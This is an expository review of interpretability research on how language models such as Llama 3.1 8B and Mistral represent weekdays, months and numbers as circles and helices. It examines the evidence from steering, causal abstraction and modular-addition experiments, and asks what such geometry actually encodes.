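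Here, an intermediate value also differs clearly from a blend of two others. An equal blend of two normal distributions centered on 300 and 700, each with a standard deviation of 100, has a mean of 500. Its standard deviation is √(100² + 200²), or about 224, because the numbers fall into two separate groups, whereas a single distribution around 500 has a standard deviation of 100. When Sarfati and colleagues steered the model in a straight line from 300 towards 700, the predictions at a mean of 500 were much too spread out. When they followed the curve, the mean moved to 500 and the standard deviation stayed close to 100.

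Intermediate states also appeared without steering. In one test, the numbers switched abruptly from around 300 to around 700. The mean of the model's predictions changed quickly, but their spread widened at first and took about 300 numbers to settle. The activations therefore moved between the two regions through states of greater uncertainty, varying in both mean and spread, rather than staying on the curve for a standard deviation of 100.

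Sarfati and colleagues worked only with numbers, and they note that continuous quantities are harder to find in ordinary language. They also found that simply adding the two curves doesn't produce the surface that covers every combination of mean and standard deviation, so knowing each curve separately isn't enough to predict where a particular belief lies.

Wurgaft and colleagues report another continuous case in the same paper as their weekday results. They trained a network to predict the next frame of a simple simulation in which a car tries to climb out of a valley. When they steered the network along a curve fitted to the car's position, its images showed the car at successive places on the hill. When they steered in a straight line, the car was blurred or its position was ambiguous. A halfway point has a clear meaning here because the image shows the car halfway.

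### Feature fields

*Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields* (Yocum, Allen and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature field as a feature whose value is a whole function over some space. This description covers both weekdays and beliefs. For the numbers task, the function could assign a score to every possible mean. For weekdays, it would assign a score to each of the seven days.

A linear field probe computes such a function from an activation by assigning a vector Ψ(*z*) to each value *z*. The score for *z* is the dot product of the activation with Ψ(*z*). Yocum and colleagues prove that the arrangement of these vectors determines which functions the network can represent linearly.

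On a plain circle, the arrangement allows very little. If Ψ(*z*) = (cos *z*, sin *z*) and the activation is (*r* cos *a*, *r* sin *a*), the score for *z* is

*r* cos *a* cos *z* + *r* sin *a* sin *z* = *r* cos(*z* − *a*)

This function always has a single peak, at *a*. An activation in this plane can represent "Tuesday, fairly strongly", but it can't give Monday and Wednesday high scores and Tuesday a low one. That takes more dimensions, as does using a threshold to pick out arbitrary groups of days.

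Sarfati and colleagues trained a linear probe for each of their nine means and argue that the probes together form a field. Probes for nearby means pointed in similar directions, and interpolating between the probes for 300 and 400 approximated the one for 350. They contrast this with categories such as cats, dogs, horses and raccoons, which have no natural order to interpolate along. But a ring of seven points could pass the same test, because the average of Monday and Wednesday points towards Tuesday. Predicting a known value from its neighbours shows that the values are ordered, but not whether there are other values between them. That depends on whether the function is defined over a continuous space or only seven points.

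### What would count as evidence of continuity

Gupta and colleagues count a representation as continuous only if intermediate activations occur naturally and affect later behaviour as an intermediate value of the concept should. A smooth fitted curve is not evidence that either condition is met.

To meet the first condition, researchers need inputs whose meaning lies between the known values. They also have to subtract the shifts that all the values share and show that the remaining shift is larger than the shift unrelated words cause. The weekday ring does poorly on all these tests, at least for the hours, uncertain days and web text that Gupta and colleagues tried.

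The second condition requires a task in which an intermediate value and a blend of two values lead to different answers, such as asking how many hours remain until noon on Friday. If "Tuesday" means noon on Tuesday, the answer is 72 hours, and for Wednesday it is 48. An activation that represents the midnight between them should give 60, whereas a blend of the two days should split the probability between 72 and 48. Asking the model to name the day wouldn't distinguish these cases, because both could give each day a probability of 50%. The steering should take place early enough for later layers to compute the answer, and the model first has to be able to answer such questions without steering.

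The evidence therefore suggests that Llama 3.1 8B represents a weekday's name as seven points rather than a continuous ring, and that similar models probably do too. Gupta and colleagues warn against generalising to other manifolds, because weekdays are themselves discrete. They propose applying the same tests to colour, where intermediate values are easier to specify.

### A variable with seven values

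The days can still be values of one variable rather than seven unrelated features, because a variable can have just a few separate values, as with colour. For example, a program can store the day of the week as a whole number from 0 to 6, and that number is a variable even if 2.5 has no meaning. Seven separate points have an intrinsic dimension of zero, while the curve that a researcher draws through them has an intrinsic dimension of one.

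Two findings support treating the days as one variable. Gupta and colleagues found that the shortest closed route through the seven centroids visits the days in calendar order. They measured this in the full activation space, so the order is not an artefact of projecting the activations onto a plane. Wurgaft and colleagues found that when Llama answers a calendar question, it gives most of the probability to one day and most of the rest to that day's neighbours. There would be no reason to expect either result if the days were seven unrelated features. Neither finding shows that the network adds days by moving around the ring.

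The experiments with clock times also suggest that the network represents a moment in the week with two variables, one for the day and one for the hour. This makes it easy to change the hour without changing the day. But 11 pm on Tuesday and 1 am on Wednesday differ in both variables, although they are only two hours apart, so the network has to combine the variables to work out the time between them.

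## Months of the year and which variable their circle encodes

Engels and colleagues found circles for both weekdays and months. It seems obvious which variable the weekday circle encodes, but the month circle is less clear, because a month's place in the calendar is correlated with its season, its typical temperature and the words people use when they write about it. Recent work explains how such a circle can arise from the text a model learns from, which makes it harder to say what the circle encodes.

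### Why months form a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the circle for word embeddings. These models, which give each word one fixed vector, learn only from how often words occur near each other. Training such a model roughly amounts to finding vectors whose dot products match a table of scores, one for each pair of words:

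score(*i*, *j*) = 2(*Pᵢⱼ* − *PᵢPⱼ*) / (*Pᵢⱼ* + *PᵢPⱼ*)

Here *Pᵢⱼ* is the probability of finding words *i* and *j* close together, and *PᵢPⱼ* is what that probability would be if the words were unrelated. The score is positive for pairs that occur together more often than they would by chance.

In English Wikipedia, the score for two months depends almost entirely on how far apart they are. January and February, for example, score about the same as November and December. Let *C*(*d*) be the score for months *d* apart, where *d* runs from 0 to 6 because the year wraps around. The twelve-by-twelve table of scores is then circulant, meaning each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front.

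Number the months *m* = 0 to 11, choose a whole number *k*, and multiply the table by the list of values cos(30°*km*). The result for month *m* adds up the cosines of all twelve months, each weighted by its score with *m*. The months *d* before and *d* after *m* have the same score, and their cosines combine:

cos(30°*k*(*m* − *d*)) + cos(30°*k*(*m* + *d*)) = 2 cos(30°*kd*) cos(30°*km*)

Every term therefore contains cos(30°*km*), so the table only multiplies the list by a constant:

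*λₖ* = *C*(0) + 2*C*(1) cos(30°*k*) + 2*C*(2) cos(60°*k*) + ... + 2*C*(5) cos(150°*k*) + *C*(6) cos(180°*k*)

A list with this property is an eigenvector of the table, and the constant is its eigenvalue. The sines work the same way and have the same constant. For the dot products to reproduce the table, month *m* needs the coordinates

√(*λₖ*/6) × (cos 30°*km*, sin 30°*km*)

for each *k* from 1 to 5, plus one coordinate that alternates between odd and even months. With *k* = 1, the months lie 30° apart on a circle. With *k* = 2, they lie 60° apart and go round twice.

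Suppose *C*(0) is 1 and the score halves with each month of separation. Then *λ*₁ is 1.98, *λ*₂ is 0.98 and *λ*₃ is 0.61. The first circle accounts for 44% of the variance among the months and the second for 22%, so a PCA plot of two components shows a plain circle. Adding a third component bends the circle into a saddle. Modell and colleagues explained such bends by the functions that a weighted sum can compute because of them, but in this example the bends follow from how quickly the scores fall off.

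The real figures are close to those in this example. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, used 17 million words of Wikipedia and measured eigenvalues of 2.17 and 1.59 for the first circle and 0.88 and 0.76 for the second. Perfect symmetry would make the two eigenvalues in each pair equal. The cosine similarity between a month's predicted and actual positions averaged 0.96, compared with 0.35 when they shuffled the months. They first discarded most occurrences of "may", because only about one in six seemed to refer to the month.

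Karkada and colleagues found a similar circle in Gemma 2 2B. The derivation covers only word embeddings, though, so the case for applying it to language models depends on similarities like this one.

### The circle without months side by side

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle comes only from months appearing near other months. They describe removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but in practice they edited the co-occurrence table, setting every score between two months to zero, as if months appeared together only by chance. They then built 1,000-dimensional vectors for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and their dot products were close to the deleted scores, so the circle seems to have another source as well.

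The explanation is that many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. Karkada and colleagues model this with a latent variable, a quantity that affects the text without appearing in it, which here is the time of year *t*. The probability of word *i* at time *t* is

*P*(*i* | *t*) = *P*(*i*) × (1 + *g*(*t* − *tᵢ*))

where *tᵢ* is the time of year when the word is most common and *g* is a bump that averages zero over the year. If *t* is the only thing that links two words, their score depends only on the interval between their peak times. All the seasonal words together then have one large circulant table, of which the months are a small part.

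The eigenvalues of this table grow with the number of seasonal words, so deleting the 144 entries for the months hardly changes the largest ones. Compression is essential because vectors with as many dimensions as there are words would have to match the deleted scores too, whereas 1,000-dimensional vectors keep only the strongest patterns in the vocabulary.

Karkada and colleagues checked this with a much smaller table of only the twelve months and ten seasonal words. The scores between months were still zero, and the months again formed a circle. When they used the number words from "one" to "seventeen" instead, the order was lost.

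*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* finds that the months form a circle in an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage, and the network compressed this record into 1,000 numbers. "Christmas" pointed in roughly the same direction as "December", which helped the network reconstruct "Christmas" when a passage contained both words. When a passage contained all the months, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancelled out.

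With enough dimensions, the autoencoder no longer needs this overlap. As its size increased, the months became nearly perpendicular to one another, while the first ten Roman numerals kept an ordered arrangement. But in word embeddings the dot products have to match the scores, so extra dimensions don't remove the circle. Whether a circle is a way of saving space therefore depends on what the training requires.

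The paper calls the months in its autoencoder presence-coding features, meaning that each is a yes-or-no property and the circle comes from correlations among them. It contrasts them with the circle in a network trained on modular addition, which is addition that wraps around like hours on a clock. Each pair of numbers appeared only once in that network's data, so the data had no correlations that could produce a circle, and the network needed sines and cosines to calculate the answer. The paper proposes telling the two apart by checking whether the arrangement matches how often the features occur together. The months pass this check, but a language model could get its circle from correlations in the text and also use it to calculate.

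### Chords, stars and the missing starting point

Storan and colleagues extend the argument from intervals on a circle to any group, a set of operations we can combine and undo, such as moving every month forward by one. If the operations leave the scores between words unchanged, they determine the possible coordinates of the vectors, and the text determines only how large each coordinate is.

They tested this on the 24 major and minor chords in 371 Bach chorales. Moving all the chords up or down by the same amount leaves their scores nearly unchanged, and so does a mirror operation that swaps major and minor. The theory predicts interlocking circles of major and minor chords, and the embeddings matched this prediction with a cosine similarity of 0.98. The chords follow the circle of fifths, which musicians have long used to describe which keys are related.

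For stars, the operations are rotations of the sky, and the theory predicts a sphere with higher-frequency waves on top of it. Storan and colleagues found both in the activations of Mistral Large 2, a 123-billion-parameter language model, for 188 stars and constellations. They caution that most families of words probably don't have such symmetry.

The symmetry that explains the circle also means we can't tell from the circle which point is January. Storan and colleagues prove that the choice of starting month makes no difference to the embeddings. We can also reverse the direction of the year, because the score for two months is the same in either order. We can therefore relabel the months in 24 ways (twelve starting points and two directions) without changing any score between them.

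Other words can anchor the circle of months, since "December" lies near "Christmas". But this only gives one word's position relative to another, and we would still have to ask which variable the position of "Christmas" encodes.

### Candidates for the variable

The circle could encode a month's position in the calendar, its season, its temperature, the day of the year, or only which words appear near the month's name in text.

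Temperature alone is the easiest variable to rule out. If the months were arranged only by temperature, April and October would fall at the same point wherever they are equally warm, and the year would run up and down a line. The shape of the curve can rule out variables that give different months the same value.

The curve's shape can't determine which of the variables that fit it is the one encoded. Suppose the curve places calendar angle *a* at the point *γ*(*a*), and let *s* = *h*(*a*), where *h* is any continuous one-to-one map from the circle to itself. The same curve then places *s* at *γ*(*h*⁻¹(*s*)), so *s* describes the curve as completely as *a* does. For example, *s* could be the time since the northern winter solstice, which is *a* plus about 10°, or an angle that increases faster through summer than through winter.

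If lengths along a manifold reflect distances between values, as Modell and colleagues argue, an angle that changes faster in summer would be a poor fit for the encoded variable, because the months are evenly spaced around the circle. Calendar position and northern season would fit equally well, because they differ only by a 10° shift, which changes no distances.

The day of the year is nearly as hard to separate from the month. Months differ in length, but this changes the spacing between the middles of neighbouring months by less than 2°, too little to detect in these data. When Karkada and colleagues treated each date, such as "January 1", as a single word, the 365 dates traced the predicted curves. So the arcs between months can contain meaningful points, at least in word embeddings, but this doesn't show that the word "January" encodes a day.

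The last candidate, word co-occurrence, has direct support in cases where the vectors reflect the text rather than the calendar. Years are evenly spaced in time, but Karkada and colleagues' curve of years has kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers in great detail. The vector for "May" lies off the circle of months because the word is also a verb.

In Gemma 2 2B, by contrast, the distortion depended on the prompt. It persisted through the layers when Karkada and colleagues gave the model only the word "May", but faded when they used "The month of the year is May". The model's activation therefore depends on what the word means in context and not only on how people use it overall. This suggests that the model represents May as a month and not just as a string of letters, but it doesn't show which property of the month the model encodes.

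### What could fix the content

Philosophers have proposed several kinds of facts that could determine what an internal state represents when its shape doesn't.

One proposal is that a state represents whatever it reliably occurs with. The activation for "July" occurs most reliably with the word "July". Its link to the actual month is weaker, because people often write about things that are absent, past, future or imaginary (Williams, 2025, *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*). Covariation slightly favours calendar position over season, because July is the seventh month everywhere but its season depends on the hemisphere.

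If what the circle represents depends instead on how later layers use the activation, it could represent different variables in different tasks. A layer that helps to answer "Do I need a coat in July?" uses the circle to get the season, while one that works out which month comes next uses it to get the month's place in the calendar. Month addition doesn't distinguish these variables, because "two months later" is a 60° turn whether the angle measures time since New Year's Day or since the winter solstice.

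Ruth Millikan and others have argued that what a state represents depends on what it was selected for. The standard puzzle is a frog that snaps at small, dark, moving things. Snapping helped its ancestors because those things were usually flies, so the frog's state might represent either flies or small, dark, moving things. For a network, training takes the place of evolution. It favoured vectors that help to predict words, so perhaps they represent patterns in text. But the words around "July" are useful partly because July is warm where many writers live, so one could equally say that the vectors represent season, just as the frog's state might represent flies. Selection can't settle whether the vectors represent calendar position or season unless the training text included enough cases in which the two differ.

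The remaining proposal, structural correspondence, seems well suited to manifolds. On this view, a set of internal states represents a set of things when the relations among the states mirror the relations among the things. For example, neighbouring months have neighbouring activations.

The mathematician Max Newman raised the classic objection in 1928, in response to Bertrand Russell's view that science reveals only the structure of the physical world. Newman argued that any collection with enough members has any structure we like, because we can always define relations that produce it. Twelve activations on a circle correspond to the months, but also to the hours on a clock face and the twelve major chords. With suitably chosen relations, they correspond to any twelve objects. If correspondence were enough for representation, the activations would represent all of these.

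Williams accepts that correspondences are easy to find, but argues that one counts only if the system exploits it in a way that explains its success. For example, the connections between place cells in a rat's brain reflect which places are close together. In several models of route planning, the brain uses these connections to find a short path, so the correspondence helps to explain how the rat reaches its goal. The spoons fail this condition because their match with the activations explains nothing the network does. Season and calendar position could both meet it, if the network succeeds at tasks that depend on each.

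Williams also warns that a match with one structure can be an artefact of a match with another. The circle of months may be such a case. In Karkada and colleagues' theory, it matches the calendar because it matches how months co-occur in text, which follows the calendar. But a representation can be indirect. Someone who has never left the tropics can still have beliefs about Norway after learning from books that it is dark there in December. Whether the circle represents the calendar depends on whether the calendar, beyond the statistics of the text, is needed to explain why the network answers correctly.

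### Testing with the southern hemisphere

July is a winter month in Melbourne, so activations for July there should depend on whether the circle encodes calendar position or season. Karkada and colleagues did not include such a test, so what follows is a proposal.

Researchers could give a language model sentences such as "In Melbourne, it was July" and "In Chicago, it was July". The city comes first so that the activation at "July" can reflect it. They would record the activations for all twelve months in each city, subtract that city's average as in the weekday experiments, and compare each month's angle between cities. They would then do the same for early and late dates in one month.

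| If the circle encodes | July in Melbourne and in Chicago | 5 July and 25 July in one city |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar month | Same angle | Same angle |
| Day of the year | Same angle | About 20° apart |
| Season | Opposite sides | About 20° apart |

Cities near the equator would provide a further check. If the circle encodes season, it should shrink for Singapore, where summer and winter temperatures hardly differ, but if it encodes position in the calendar, it should stay the same size.

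The comparison between cities can't distinguish July's position in the calendar from the words that usually appear near "July", since neither needs to change with the city. To separate them, researchers could describe the month without naming it, as in "the seventh month of the year". If the activation at the end of the phrase is at July's angle, the circle doesn't depend on the word "July".

The model must also answer correctly when asked whether July is cold in Melbourne, because otherwise an unchanged angle would show only that it lacks the information. If it answers correctly and the angle stays the same, the season could still be encoded elsewhere in the activation, as the hour was for weekdays. To check this, researchers would need to train a probe for season on some cities and test it on others. They should also repeat the comparison at several layers, because the network could look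 up the month first and compute the season later.

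## Calendar arithmetic and whether the model computes with the circle

Month addition can show whether a model uses a month's position on the circle as a quantity or only to tell the months apart. If its later layers use position as a quantity, the model encodes a variable and not just a set of labels, though month addition can't settle which variable.

We can look for three signs that the model computes with the circle of months. Moving an activation 30° around the circle should make the answer one month later, whatever the starting month. Moving it to a point halfway between two months should give a result halfway between theirs. And the model should use one mechanism for all months, with the same neurons adding two months to January and to August.

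No single sign is enough to show that a model computes with the circle. A memorised table of correct answers also gives equal effects for equal displacements, because replacing Monday with Tuesday makes every answer one day later. Uncertainty between two days can look like an intermediate effect. A mechanism that copies day names from one position in the text to another works for every day without treating days as quantities.

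### Addition by rotation in small transformers

The clearest example of a network that computes with a circle is in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised these pairs and failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, so it must have learned a general method.

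The method is easier to follow with 12 numbers than with 113. Suppose the network has to add 8 and 6 and give the remainder after division by 12. It first places each number on a circle, 30° apart, so 8 is at 240°, with coordinates (−0.5, −0.87), and 6 is at 180°, with coordinates (−1, 0). It then combines the two points with the angle-addition formulas:

cosine of the sum = (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5

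sine of the sum = (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87

This is the point at 60°, the angle for 2. Finally, the network gives each possible answer *c* a score of cos(60° − 30°*c*), a weighted sum of the point's two coordinates. The answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8 scores −1.

With 113 numbers on one circle, the right answer would score only 0.0015 higher than its neighbours. The network widens this gap by using five circles, on which consecutive numbers are 45°, 112°, 131°, 134° and 166° apart. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores −1.97. Accuracy fell to chance when Nanda and colleagues removed the components for these five circles, and performance improved slightly when they removed those for all the other possible circles.

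Researchers later called this method the Clock, and *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) described a second one. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) explain in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that a Pizza network averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The average of the points for 8 and 6 is (−0.75, −0.43), at 210°, which is half of 420°. The average for 11 and 3, which also add to 14, is at 30°. Doubling either angle gives 60°, so the later steps have to treat opposite points as the same answer. The average also gets closer to the circle's centre as the two inputs get further apart, and for 9 and 3 it is exactly at the centre, so it has no angle. A network with several circles can get around this, because a pair that cancels on one circle need not cancel on the others.

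The same training data can lead to either method, depending on the training settings, and one network can use both. McCracken and colleagues argue that both methods implement the same algorithm. In their account, each neuron responds to a set of numbers that are close together on its circle, and the network finds the answer where these sets overlap. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

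Whichever description is right, position on the circles works as a quantity in these networks. The same weights handle every pair, and increasing one input by one turns the result by the same angle, whatever the input's starting value. The networks received only whole numbers, but the formulas also give results for values in between. On the 12-number circle, 8.5 plus 6 would give 75°, halfway between 2 and 3, which would tie at 0.97.

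### Moving a weekday around its circle

Engels and colleagues tested whether language models use their weekday and month circles for similar sums. They gave models prompts such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is", covering all seven starting days and durations of one to seven days.

| Model | Weekday questions correct (of 49) | Month questions correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
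| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 has both circles but did about as well as guessing, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

In Mistral and Llama, Engels and colleagues changed the activation at the word for the starting day or month. They first reduced these activations to five principal components and fitted a linear probe that maps each day to a corner of a heptagon. They then moved the activation to another day's corner and set everything outside the plane of the circle to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the other day.

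The fit of such a probe is weak evidence for a weekday circle. The intervention is much stronger evidence, because the model had to respond correctly to an artificial point that the researchers calculated from the day's label alone. The intervention also worked when they used the plane they found by grouping SAE directions.

In Mistral, they also moved the activation to each point on a grid of angles and distances from the centre, up to twice the circle's radius, and recorded the model's top answer there. They concluded that the model encodes the day in the angle.

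These experiments show that Mistral and Llama 3 use the circle to identify the starting day, but not how they add to it. A network that reads the angle, classifies it as Wednesday and looks up the answer in a table would respond in the same way. Mistral's mistakes don't show which method it uses. It was always right when adding one or two days and always wrong when adding seven, although seven days is a full turn and should leave the day unchanged. Of its 18 wrong answers, 13 were one day too early. Rotating slightly too little for each day would cause such errors, but so would counting one day too few.

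Engels and colleagues also found a circle for the answer. At layer 25 of Mistral, at the position where the model is about to answer, they removed everything that the starting day alone or the duration alone could predict. The remainder formed a clear circle, with the answers in calendar order. They suggested that the model might produce this circle with a Clock or Pizza algorithm in its late layers.

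### Adding 6 and 8 to get February

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a different algorithm in Llama 3.1 8B. When the model answers "What month is six months after August?", it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

Llama's accuracy was one hint that it did not add months by rotating around the circle. If it rotated, four months after November should be as easy as four months after January. But Llama was right on 100% of the month questions whose sum was at most 12, 68% of those with sums from 12 to 24, and 31% of those with sums from 24 to 36. The difficulty seems to lie in going past December rather than in the size of the numbers, since the model scored 97% on ordinary sums of numbers up to 100.

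To locate the calculation, they used causal abstraction, a way of testing whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. The researcher changes a variable in the algorithm, changes the part of the network that supposedly corresponds to it, and checks whether the two changes have the same effect on the answer. The difficulty is finding the corresponding part. Feucht and colleagues searched for it with distributed alignment search, which learns a small subspace of the activation. If *h* is the activation for one prompt, *h*′ is the activation for another, and the columns of *R* are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, the swap is

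*h* + *RR*ᵀ(*h*′ − *h*)

This replaces the part of *h* inside the subspace and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, putting the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer December. The search adjusts *R* until as many swaps as possible have the predicted effect, and the researchers then measure the success rate on new pairs of prompts.

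They found that Llama does the addition at the last position in the text, in layer 18. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and an MLP, a block of neurons that processes each position separately. Just before the MLP in layer 18, they could swap the starting month (93% success) or the number of months to add (98%) using only eight-dimensional subspaces. Just after it, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 points, but they could now swap the answer (85%). The pattern at this layer was similar for weekdays, hours and ordinary addition.

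These results don't yet distinguish addition from rotation, because both algorithms have a starting month, a number of months to add and an answer. The difference is in what comes between. Adding gives 14, and rotating gives 60°, which is also the position for 2 and 26. Feucht and colleagues therefore swapped activations between calendar questions and ordinary sums:

- When they took the result from "6+8=" and put it into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. For months, it gave the predicted answer about as often as it answers such questions correctly without any intervention.
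- When they took the result from "six months after August" and put it into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14. The intervention gave the predicted number in over 60% of cases, if we also count answers that were too high by exactly 100, such as 114. It never made the model answer with a month.

The researchers took the model's internal results from two month questions and moved them into ordinary addition problems. Both questions had the answer March, but their sums were 3 and 15, and the model answered the addition problems with 3 and 15 respectively. A point on the circle of months couldn't distinguish the two sums, because both correspond to March. When the model answered a month question wrongly, such as "twenty months after October", the swap still gave the correct sum 63% of the time. The model had often added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month, such as 30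 to June.

### The neurons that add

Feucht and colleagues traced most of the addition to 28 neurons in the MLP of layer 18, about 0.2% of its total. They selected neurons whose output lies largely in the subspace for the result of an ordinary sum. Setting the 28 neurons to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, and on questions about adding up to 12 months from 81% to 37%. Setting all the other neurons in the MLP to zero instead reduced accuracy only to 86% and 78%.

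Llama does add by combining angles, but it uses circles for numbers instead of the circle of months. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods that suit decimal notation, such as 2, 5 and 10. The circle with period 10 has 8 at 288° and 6 at 216°. These add up to 504°, or 144° after subtracting a full turn, which is the angle for 4, the last digit of 14.

The neurons are also suited to this arithmetic, because the angle-addition formulas require products and each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of its input. On questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons have one sum that depends mostly on the starting hour and another that depends mostly on the number of hours to add. The same neurons work across tasks, so one with period 10 responds similarly to seven hours after 06:00 and seven months after June.

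Steering gave weaker support. Feucht and colleagues trained probes for these circles on ordinary sums, then used the probes to set the sum in a calendar question to another value. This worked on average, but they had to make the circles ten times larger than usual, and it largely failed on some prompts, such as "three months after January".

It is less clear how the model numbers the weekdays. Swaps with ordinary sums worked best if Monday counted as 5, but steering worked best if Saturday counted as 0. The researchers acknowledge that they don't understand this numbering, although the 28 neurons clearly matter for weekday questions too.

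### Reading the circle without turning it

The two sets of experiments are compatible because they concern different steps. Engels and colleagues changed the activation at the name of the starting day, in early layers. Later layers get from the circle there which day or month the question is about. Evidence from Llama 3.1 8B suggests that the model then brings this information to the last position, where it adds the month, as the number 8, to the other number, and that later layers convert the sum back to a month.

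This also explains why Feucht and colleagues found no circle where the model adds. Circular probes found a circle for the starting month at that month's name, but couldn't reliably find one for the answer at the last position until layers 22 to 25, well after layer 18. The probes searched only the five largest principal components, so they could have missed a small circle. In Mistral, the answer's circle was hidden until the researchers subtracted other influences. The swaps that kept 3 and 15 apart are therefore better evidence than the missing circle. Mistral may likewise form its circle at layer 25 after adding, but experiments on Llama alone can't establish this.

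Two of the 28 neurons give another reason to think that the model identifies the month before adding. They respond to whether a sum is odd or even, which depends on whether the month's number is odd or even. No single weighted sum and threshold can separate odd from even months on a flat circle, so the model either uses other dimensions of the month's representation or first converts the angle into a particular month. For weekdays, Engels and colleagues got nearly the full effect in early layers with only a flat circle, which suggests that later layers can convert an angle into a particular day. Such a conversion would also fit the seven steps that Gupta and colleagues found when they steered around the ring of weekdays.

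By the three signs, the sum in Llama 3.1 8B is a better candidate for a variable than the circle of months. Different sums produced matching numbers when moved into another prompt, and one set of neurons handles numbers, months and hours. Evidence of intermediate values is missing, but questions about clock times, such as what time it will be four hours after 13:30, might provide it.

The model could still use the circle to convert the sum to a month, a step that Feucht and colleagues did not analyse. At 30° per month, a sum of 14 would be at 420°, which is the same position as 60°, or February. But this would make 2, 14 and 26 equally easy to convert, and the model gets much worse as the sum grows. Feucht and colleagues also warn that their results may not hold for other models, and they did not test questions such as "what month is four months before July?"

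### Whether a flexible map can find any algorithm

The evidence for addition relies on causal abstraction. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, this method can map any network onto any algorithm if the map can be as complicated as we like. We would then learn nothing about the network from a successful test.

For example, suppose a network adds *a* and *b*, and someone claims that it first computes the difference *a* − *b* and then adds 2*b*. If every pair of inputs gives a different activation, a flexible enough map can recover *a* and *b* from the activation and relabel them as a difference and *b*. To test the claim, we take the difference from 10 + 3, which is 7, and substitute it for the difference in 8 + 6, keeping *b* = 6. The claimed algorithm gives 7 + 2 × 6 = 19. The map can convert a difference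 of 7 and a *b* of 6 back into the activation for 13 + 6, so the network also outputs 19. The claim passes this test for every pair of sums for which such an activation exists, even if the network never computes a difference.

Sutter and colleagues also demonstrated the problem in practice, using a task in which a model has to work out who receives something, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". With non-linear maps, the swaps succeeded 100% of the time in language models with random weights, which can't do the task.

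They note that the problem doesn't arise if the map has to be linear. The dilemma in their title is that a linear map may miss information that a network encodes non-linearly, but we don't know how much extra complexity to allow. They also found that the map needed for perfect success became simpler as training progressed, which offers a partial guide.

Feucht and colleagues used linear maps, so the proof doesn't apply to their result. Restricting the maps to linear ones doesn't rule out circles either, because swapping a subspace that contains a circle's plane also swaps the position on the circle.

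Their strongest reply is that the swaps between tasks succeeded without being trained for. They fitted the subspaces for months and for ordinary sums separately, and neither search optimized for turning "6+8=" into February. In the example of the false difference, the map passes because it can rebuild whatever activation the test requires. A linear subspace fitted to month questions can't do this when applied to an ordinary sum. The effect of removing the 28 neurons is further evidence, because setting neurons to zero involves no map, although the researchers had used the subspace to choose the neurons.

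Linear maps can still fit by chance, especially when researchers try many layers and subspace sizes. A useful control would fit subspaces of the same size to a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with random weights. If the swaps within a task worked there too, only the swaps between tasks and the experiments on neurons would count as evidence that the trained model adds.

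## Numbers on a helix and the test of measurement theory

Llama 3.1 8B answers questions about months by adding numbers on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. Whole numbers are a good case for asking what kind of quantity a network represents, because we know that a faithful representation has to preserve their order, the equal steps between them, and their sums.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) proposed that language models place numbers on a helix and add by rotating it. They studied GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, along with Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. When asked to add every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J got 80.5% of the sums right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

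### One line and four circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark started with GPT-J's activations for the numbers 0 to 360 after its first layer. They applied a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly a sequence repeats at each period, and found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. Part of the activation therefore repeats every ten numbers. Another part grows steadily, since the first principal component for the numbers 0 to 99 is close to a straight line. They combined the two in one formula:

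activation for *a* ≈ *a* × *u* + Σ [cos(360°*a*/*T*) × *v*ₜ + sin(360°*a*/*T*) × *w*ₜ]

The sum runs over the periods *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100, and *u*, *v*ₜ and *w*ₜ are vectors that a regression finds separately for each layer. A line with one circle would trace a spring shape, so the version with four circles is called a generalized helix. It has nine parameters in the sense that it uses nine functions of *a*, one for the line and two for each circle. For whole numbers, the sine at period 2 is always zero, so only eight contribute.

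They tested the fit by patching. They gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, replaced the activation at that number with the one the formula gives for *a*, and measured how much the right answer's score rose. The table shows the largest rise at any layer.

| What replaces the activation | *a* + *b* | *a* − 23 | *a* divided by 5, rounded down | *a* × 1.5 | Solve *x* − *a* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
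| The real activation for *a* | 8.34 | 7.45 | 5.48 | 7.86 | 6.70 |
| Its first nine principal components | 6.13 | 6.16 | 5.24 | 6.65 | 4.77 |
| The helix | 7.21 | 7.05 | 4.55 | 5.16 | 4.56 |
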